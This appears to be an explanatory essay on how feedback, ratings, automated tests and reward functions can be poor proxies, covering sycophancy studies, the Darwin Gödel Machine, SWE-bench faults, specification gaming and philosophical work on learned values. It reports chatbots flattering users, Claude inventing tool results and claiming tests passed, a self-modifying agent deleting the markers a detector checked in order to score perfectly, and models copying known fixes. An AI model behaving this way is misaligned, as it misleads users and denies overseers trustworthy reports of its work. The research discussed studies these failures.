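*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) provides evidence on how flattery affects the people who receive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The first set had 3,027 requests for advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and for each of these posts readers had voted that the poster did. The third had 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A language model then judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

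On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure is probably a gap in percentage points, because people's rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases, and their endorsement rate for the harmful actions was 47 per cent. People's rate for the advice questions was 39 per cent. The rates for advice and harmful actions exclude answers that took no clear side, which left only 885 answers to the advice questions for the median model.

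Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in the United States, registering their analyses in advance. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four disputes where Reddit readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They were not told the readers' verdict. Each read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. One of these experiments (804 people) also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other (801 people) varied whether it claimed to come from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do.

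The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply on seven-point scales, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
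| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the live chats, the flattered group felt about 25 per cent more in the right and was about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. A warmer tone made no significant difference to these judgements. People rated replies more highly if they thought a person had written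 them, but those replies influenced them no more than replies labelled as AI.

The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral group, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. No outside readers had judged the conflicts in the live chats, so some of the people who felt more justified may have been correct. The experiments also followed a single interaction and mostly measured what people said they would do.

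In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026), Perry endorses the conclusion that sycophantic AI distorts social judgement. In a July letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of rewarding models for what users prefer, but questions some of the study's methods. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objections that online commenters may be a poor guide to real social life, where people also flatter each other, and that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic.

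In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues answered that the right comparison depends on whether people treat the chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor or an assistant. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute because many people see AI as neutral. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. It is not known whether the user's friends would have sided with her more often than strangers did.

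### Rating an answer that has changed your mind

Suppose Maria asks a chatbot whether she owes her brother an apology. She presses thumbs-down on a candid reply that says she does, and thumbs-up on a flattering reply that convinces her she doesn't. Both ratings are sincere, but her belief that the flattering reply is correct came from the reply itself. The family with the heating controller would have a similar problem if they put its sensor on top of a radiator. A million more ratings like Maria's would precisely measure how people feel after being flattered, but would still leave out the views of people like her brother, who don't get to rate the replies.

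Approval is better evidence when users can check the answer independently. A programmer knows whether the code ran, and a traveller finds out whether the train left at the stated time. Users are also the best judges of whether a reply was too long or missed their question. In these cases the chatbot has much less influence over the standard users judge it by.

Asking for ratings later can also help. Maria might change hers after a month in which her brother doesn't call. But if she never apologises and they stop speaking, she may still believe the advice was good, so later ratings can contain the same error.

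Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this problem in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They searched for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that should reflect their values. Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common severe problem, and it occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and any rating they gave before then could not reflect that regret.

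Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself. No one can tell from the ratings alone whether a user has lost control of a decision or gladly handed it over.

### Reasons to listen to users anyway

User feedback is still evidence of what people want, and a company that ignored it would have to rely on its employees' tastes. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also helped expose the flattery in the April update. Many of the examples they shared were deliberately absurd, like the cereal cafe, and someone who invents a bad business idea to test a chatbot is unlikely to believe its praise. These users' complaints were good evidence that the model broke OpenAI's rule, but weaker evidence of what most users preferred, because they were an unusually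 vocal group.

A company needs a reason to overrule its users beyond its belief that candour is good for them. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some people found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. A recently bereaved user may want comfort and have no use for an assessment of how she is coping. The case for overruling a user is stronger when the answer she wants would be false or would harm somebody else, or when she is in danger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Such cases can justify safeguards even if users rate the conversations highly, though they do not show how often the chatbot caused the crisis.

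The *Model Spec* proposes a compromise in which the chatbot briefly points out when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respects her decision once she understands. By default, it should assume that those goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. OpenAI chose these default goals, and some users would choose others. ChatGPT now also lets people choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". A choice made before asking for advice is better evidence of what someone wants than a rating afterwards, because the advice could not have influenced it.

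## Coding agents scored by automated tests

An automated software test runs a program on chosen inputs, compares the outputs with the expected ones and reports a pass or a failure. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, changing and running code, can therefore collect many precise test results on its work without anyone giving an opinion. Researchers use these results to rank agents, and in one experiment an agent used them to rebuild itself.

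### An agent that edits its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple agent built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then has four steps:

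1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many offspring lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and automated tests score the results.
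4. The system archives the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Only the code around the language model changes, and the agents cannot alter the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in Python projects. Polyglot covers several languages, and most of its tasks involve writing a solution in a single file. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

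| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a tool that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of the whole file, and learned to try a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

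The full system outperformed two controls designed to show which of its parts mattered. In the first, the original agent, rather than its improved successors, made all the modifications, and its gains soon tapered off. In the second, the system had no archive and always modified the latest version, so one bad change held back every later version.

On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the best agent scored 38.0 per cent, compared with 30.7 on the full benchmark. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so the lower figure is the better estimate. The agent developed on SWE-bench also doubled its score on Polyglot, which was not used to select it. This is good evidence that the SWE-bench score tracked some general coding skill, although the agent developed on Polyglot gained only a little on SWE-bench.

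The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two systems by other researchers that build on the idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure for a whole family of related agents. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

### A perfect score without the markers

Zhang and colleagues also gave the system a different objective: to produce agents that made up tool use less often. In long sessions, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as ordinary text, including a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything.

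To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the record whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents attempted three tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each, the first for not inventing tool use and the second for using real tools every time the program called the model.

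One agent averaged 1.67 points by legitimate means, after its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped inserting the markers that the detector looked for, against its instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the underlying problem remained. Faster search would only have found this shortcut sooner, much as it approaches a wrong target sooner in Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5.

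The second agent scored higher, but its code contained evidence that it had gamed the score. Zhang and colleagues monitored code changes as well as scores, and the archive preserved each agent's ancestry, so they could read the modification that had removed the markers. They had already hidden the detector's code from the agents, because agents gamed the score more often when they could see it, but this evidently did not prevent gaming altogether.

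### Tests that reject correct programs

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main results depend on SWE-bench Verified, which turned out to have faults. Each task in the original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, comes from a problem that developers of an open-source project had already fixed. The agent sees the problem report and the code as it was before the fix. Its patch, or code change, has to pass tests that the old code failed and tests that check that everything else still works. The agent does not see any of these tests.

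Some of the original tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues described all 500 as solvable. The research organisation Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10 per cent were flawed.

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems it audited.

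In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct program did not need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name was not in the task description, so a working solution that used a different one would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems.

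OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. This selection also made the audit poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong programs, since those tests produce passes.

The score helped OpenAI choose which problems to audit. But the auditors found no serious fault in 56 of those problems, so repeated failure could mean either a bad test or a hard problem. Only people who read the task, the tests and the code could tell which.

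A higher score was ambiguous too, because the tasks and their solutions were public and some were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the task did not mention. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three leading models about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the developers' fix or details of the problem for some tasks.

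If the other 418 problems were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent. A higher score would largely reflect how well the model guessed or remembered what the faulty tests required.

### A steep rise on a faulty benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30 per cent of these tasks were broken.

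This time an automated filter examined the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

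In both of its reviews, OpenAI found overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that accepted incomplete work. The engineers chose the last of these as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the public tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1 per cent.

A score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes. The agent review counted 200 tasks as broken, which leaves 531, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken tasks. These passes count towards the score even though some of the tests may have been too lenient and some models may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

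Such errors matter beyond the rankings, because OpenAI uses coding evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to release. A model can look less capable than it is if the tests reject correct programs, or more capable if they accept wrong ones.

### Flawed scores and flawed environments

Sometimes an agent avoids doing the task even though the test is sound. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both this paper and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

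An agent with a flawed reward follows the rules and earns points for something its designers did not want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race. The usual remedy is to change what earns points.

In a flawed environment, the score may describe the right result, but the agent can score well by a route the designers forgot to block. For example, FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs to solve mathematical problems, found where the computer's memory held the correct answer and changed it to one that was easier to match. The usual remedy for such flaws is to block the route.

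The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A copied fix may work perfectly, which is enough for a project that just wants the fault repaired, but it gives the wrong result on a benchmark meant to measure programming skill. Better tests of the finished program would not detect the copying, because identical code gets the same score whether the agent wrote it or copied it.

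Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the environment and flaws in the reward overlap, and that the same trick can count as either, depending on how researchers fix it. In experiments with the war game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary, so it counts as a flaw in the environment. If they had deducted points for leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classed it as a flaw in the reward.

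The missing markers could also be fixed in two ways. Zhang and colleagues could put the code that inserts the markers where agents cannot edit it, or they could give no points to an agent whose record lacks them. The first repair stops agents from tampering with the markers at all. The second penalises only missing markers, so an agent that inserted false ones might still earn points.

### Whether better tests solve the problem

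The case for better tests is strong because a bad test is relatively easy to expose. Suppose a shop asks for a program that takes 10 per cent off a price, and the only test checks that 100 becomes 90. A program that always subtracts 10 would pass that test but fail a second one that checks that 200 becomes 180. It is much harder to show that a chatbot's advice about a family quarrel was wrong.

Researchers have automated some of this work. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that extra tests for 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected 92 (15.7 per cent) of 584 patches that had passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that first adds tests for code the old tests never reached, then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass and adds tests to reject them. Developers can also check a reward against known good and bad answers before training on it.

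However, stricter tests can bring back the opposite fault of rejecting correct programs. The shop's new test would do this if it also required the program to be called `apply_discount`. The SWE-ABS method is designed to avoid this by separating its tests from the details of the developers' own fix. Its designers still need to know which behaviour is wrong, and they cannot learn that from the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compares agents' patches with the developers' patch to find differences in behaviour, but not every difference is a mistake.

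The history of these benchmarks is also a reason for caution, since SWE-bench Verified was meant to repair the original and SWE-bench Pro was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified. A more capable agent may find a fault that weaker ones missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the game NetHack whose task was to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a mould that caused hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like the Oracle, and the reward function counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not discovered the trick. Dharna and colleagues recommend that designers keep distrusting an objective even after extensive testing.

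Some of what people want from code is also hard to test. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers, the developers who look after a project, would reject roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Passing the tests was therefore a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval, but METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, as a human developer would.

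### Whether to write the program at all

A maintainer may refuse even a correct and readable contribution because the project already has a similar feature or because nobody wants to maintain the new code for years. SWE-bench does not test this decision, because every task comes from a change that maintainers had already accepted. It also requires each patch to pass at least one test that the existing code fails, so an agent that recommended leaving the code alone would always fail, even if it had good reasons.

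Suppose the shop asks for a program that makes it harder for customers to cancel a subscription. The engineers could write a perfect set of tests, checking that the cancel button appears only after five screens and that every screen loads correctly. An agent that passed them all would have given the shop what it wanted. Whether the shop should want it is a question about the goal, and the customers might answer it differently from the owner.

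Zhang and colleagues call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient", because a benchmark may leave out robustness, ease of understanding and wider social values. They propose adding safety and other aims to the system's evaluation criteria. The agents could then also improve on those measures, but people would still have to decide what counts as safe and how much coding ability to give up for safety.

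## Choosing a reward by testing it against an outside criterion

If a reward turns out to be a poor proxy, a designer can try several others and keep the one with the best results. This seems a simple answer to Schaul's claim that feedback cannot correct itself, because trial and error then improves the reward as well as the behaviour. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalised this procedure in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* and tested it on simulated agents. They were interested in why animals find activities such as play and exploration rewarding when neither directly produces offspring.

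### Searching for the best reward

The search has two levels. At the inner level, an agent learns from a reward function, which assigns a reward to each situation. At the outer level, a fitness function scores the agent's whole life with a single number.

Suppose an agent A lives in an environment E and learns from a reward function r. The result is a history h, the full record of what the agent did and what happened to it. The fitness function F turns this history into a number. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

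$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here 𝓡_A is the set of candidate reward functions, and the average covers all the environments the agent might face. The agent's updates use only r. The best r depends on the agent as well as on F, because a reward that suits a fast learner may not suit a slow one.

### An agent that needs water in order to eat

In one experiment, the agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between environments. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so one drink lasts about ten steps on average.

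The obvious reward function pays the agent for not being hungry and ignores thirst. Singh and colleagues compared it with others, 3,240 in all, which gave different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps and used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation and corrects the estimate after every step. This was the best reward function:

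| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, although it has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. With some larger penalties, the agent avoided thirst but ate too little.

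A penalty for thirst probably helps because it gives the agent feedback sooner. An agent that earns reward only by eating has to walk to the water, drink, walk back and eat before it gets any sign that the drink was useful. With the penalty, drinking raises the agent's reward immediately. An agent that understood its world from the start would not need this help.

In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first half of its life, so no agent could gain fitness during that time. The best reward function still made opening boxes slightly rewarding, so the agent already knew how to open them when the food appeared. The agent could not have discovered from its own fitness up to that point that this was a good reward, but Singh and colleagues could, because they compared fitness over whole lifetimes.

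Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod made a related argument in *Coping with Complexity* (1984). In their model, a decision-maker with a mistaken picture of its surroundings can do better by changing its utility, the measure of what it values, in response to surprises. Here too, "better" means better by a standard that stays fixed when the utility changes.

Feedback from a second measure can therefore show that a reward is poor, and even lead to a better one. But the search cannot test the second measure, F, itself. If F had counted the steps without thirst, the same procedure would have found the best reward for staying near the water. As in the case of the two designers who wrote the same reward, the record of the search doesn't show whether F was the right choice.

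### Checking a robot's reward before training

The search also takes 243 million steps just to give each of the 3,240 reward functions a single lifetime. That is feasible on a simulated grid but not with a real robot. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only a few hundred runs of the policy the robot already has.

The test is for visual reward models, which use camera images to score how well a robot is following an instruction. Developers usually trust such a model if it scores successful runs above failed ones and the robot succeeds more often after training. Luo and colleagues found that even when both are true, the robot can also learn to act on the wrong object.

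They used two tasks. In the drawer task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. A run is a wrong-object failure if the arm fails to do this and instead pulls the upper drawer, which is already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further. In the stacking task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a run is a wrong-object failure if the arm stacks a decoy cube instead, which is either blue or a similar red. The simulator tracks every object, so the researchers could label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure without relying on the reward model.

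Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2 per cent of drawer runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Training on a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the researchers instead rewarded the arm for completing the task, as measured by the simulator, the success rate rose by 13.9 points. The wrong-drawer rate rose by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

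Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. A randomly chosen success had an 85 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would give 50. Against wrong-object failures alone, the chance was only 54 per cent. These made up about 17 per cent of all failures, and most of the rest made so little progress that they were easy to recognise:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

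### When a failure becomes more common

The training method raises the reward while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each run τ by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the policy before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for the runs it can replace. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* identified the same condition for flattery in chatbots.

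In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all runs together, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every run received the average score for its outcome and 1/β were 2, the formula would raise the share of successes from 17 to 30 per cent and of wrong-object failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while the share of other failures would fall from 69 to 47 per cent. Opening the wrong drawer would become more common, despite scoring slightly lower than opening the right one, because it scores much higher than runs in which the arm achieves very little.

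The check has four steps:

1. Run the existing policy once on a set of test cases.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other outcome, so these failures are compared with all runs. In the stacking task, the untrained policy picks a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mostly replaces stacking the right one, and wrong-cube stacks are therefore compared with successful stacks.

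The labels can come from a simulator or from a person watching videos. Luo and colleagues needed labels for 120 to 512 runs, compared with the 5,040 runs in a single round of training. The table covers seven of their nine studies. "Warm start" means the policy had already had some training on learned rewards.

| Task and reward | Average score, wrong object | Average score, competing runs | Predicted to increase? | Wrong-object failures, before and after training |
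|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer with its makers' training method | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, warm start | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
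| Stacking, repaired Robometer, decoy in second position | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The other two studies used different stacking arrangements. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position, so the rule predicted trouble when a near-red decoy was there. It predicted no trouble when the decoy and the target swapped places, or when the target stayed in the first position but training included both colours of decoy. In both cases, wrong-object failures fell from 18 per cent to zero. The predictions were right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues had made seven of the predictions before training.

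### A repair and its limits

The repaired reward in the table removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated run, the researchers put every object the instruction did not mention back where it had started, then had Robometer score new images of the scene. On the stacking task, training with this reward raised the success rate from 19 to 82 per cent. A simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved did not work for the drawers, because successful runs also nudged neighbouring drawers.

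Luo and colleagues also tried the trained policies on a real robot arm. It opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials before training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.8 per cent after training on the repaired version. Each policy had only 120 trials, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the direction matches the simulations.

The repair needs no labels, but someone must decide that only the objects named in the instruction matter, and the researchers need a simulator in which they can move objects back. The evidence comes from two simple tasks, and the researchers tried only the drawer task on the real arm.

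The check covers only failures that somebody has thought to define, so an arm that opened the right drawer but knocked over a glass would count as a success. The check also relies on the untrained policy's runs, so it can miss a trick that the robot discovers only during training. The rule about averages is exact only when the penalty is strong. With a weak penalty, the highest-scoring runs matter most. In one set of experiments with a simpler training method, wrong-object failures came to dominate and successes fell.

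### Why some evaluation has to be unlearned

In both studies, researchers judged an inner reward by a fixed outer criterion. Singh and colleagues used the number of steps without hunger, and Luo and colleagues used a set of rules about drawers and cubes. Netflix similarly used past tests to choose between short-term measures.

The reasons for not training directly on the outer criterion differed between the two studies. Singh's agents learned too slowly when the reward depended on fitness alone. In the drawer task, the simulator's completion measure was a better reward than Robometer, but a robot outside a simulator has no such measure unless someone provides it.

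A designer could also test the outer criterion against another one, but Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, explain why this cannot go on forever. An animal learns by changing its behaviour according to some evaluation of the results, such as pain. If it also learned that evaluation, a further evaluation must have guided the learning, so the chain has to include at least one evaluation that was not learned.

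For animals, natural selection can supply the unlearned part. An animal that enjoyed being injured would probably leave few offspring, so evolution tends to produce animals that find injury painful. In Batali and Grundy's simulations, some populations evolved fairly accurate evaluations of this kind. These evaluations also tended to distort the world in ways that could improve behaviour, just as the best reward in the water experiment treated thirst as bad in itself.

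The argument does not show that an unlearned evaluation is fixed or correct. Evolution may alter it over generations, and an engineer can rewrite it quickly. The argument also assumes that the chain of evaluations never loops back on itself, and that assumption can be challenged.

### Petersen's reply

The philosopher Steve Petersen accepts much of the argument. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he distinguishes instrumental values, which serve some further purpose, from final values, which people or machines pursue for their own sake. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen, but it will give up the queen to win the game, because winning is its final value. If the program revised that value to meet some standard, the standard would be its real final value.

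Petersen replies that a final goal can be vague enough to leave room for learning. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, may have wanted happiness all along and discovered that it did not consist in hoarding money. Petersen is content to call this learning whether Scrooge learned a new final value or learned what his old one amounted to. A machine could do something similar if its designers gave it an abstract goal and let it work out the details, for instance by inferring from people's behaviour what they find rewarding.

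To work out the details, Petersen proposes coherence reasoning, in which a system adjusts its beliefs and goals until they fit together as well as possible. Any belief or goal can be revised. He compares this to planning the seating at a wedding, where the host tries different arrangements to get the best overall mix of guests.

Petersen illustrates the difficulty with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. He invents scores in which Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen thinks some weights would really have been better for Raiffa than others, and that people worry over such choices because they are trying to find out which.

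However, a system can make its goals and beliefs agree by giving up a goal that it should have kept. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, and his example is someone who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Similarly, a heating controller that could revise its own target might lower it to 17 degrees just because the living room is at 17. The family might choose 17 degrees for good reasons, such as the gas bill, but the match between target and temperature would not show whether the reasons were good.

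Petersen also concedes that for an agent of this kind, coherence is the "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal". A system needs some goals before it can make them coherent, so designers would have to supply simple ones and rules for combining them. He admits that nobody knows the right goals and rules, and that with a very capable system, designers may get only one attempt. His account shows that the fixed part can be very abstract and that a system can learn a great deal about what it should aim for, but not that a system can do without a fixed part.

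### Dewey's reply

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey argued against the idea that people reason from fixed ends. He held that they appraise an end by considering what it takes to reach it and what else follows from reaching it. He discusses Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside, and people who like the taste go on to burn more houses. The pork is good, but nobody who took the loss of a house into account would keep getting it this way.

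For Dewey, such an appraisal depends on evidence. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, explains that Dewey regarded valuation as a special case of inquiry and did not think it needed a different method from science. People can find out what achieving an end requires and then change the end. The family with the heating controller does this when it reads the gas bill and decides to wear jumpers.

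A defender of the regress argument would answer that the family must be relying on some other end, such as having enough money for food. It is, but the family can appraise that end too, perhaps when it finds that it is spending too much on restaurants. Every appraisal takes something for granted, but not necessarily the same thing every time, just as a shop can always have somebody at the till without it always being the same person. According to McDonald's *Dewey's Theory of Values*, some readers have denied that Dewey had any notion of intrinsic value. If they are right, he would not need the chain to end in something good in itself.

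Dewey's reply therefore answers a strong version of the regress argument, which holds that people must have some end they can never question. It also shows how evidence can bear on the goal question, but it does not settle how much each loss matters, because someone who didn't care about houses could know exactly how many had burned and still want the pork.

It is also harder to apply to a machine with a fixed objective. If Singh's agent emptied a well that other agents needed, its fitness would stay the same, because F counts only the steps without hunger. An engineer could add the water level to F, but first she would have to look at the well and decide how much water is worth a meal. She could also program the agent to weigh the side effects of its goals and revise them, but it would then rely on her rule for weighing them.

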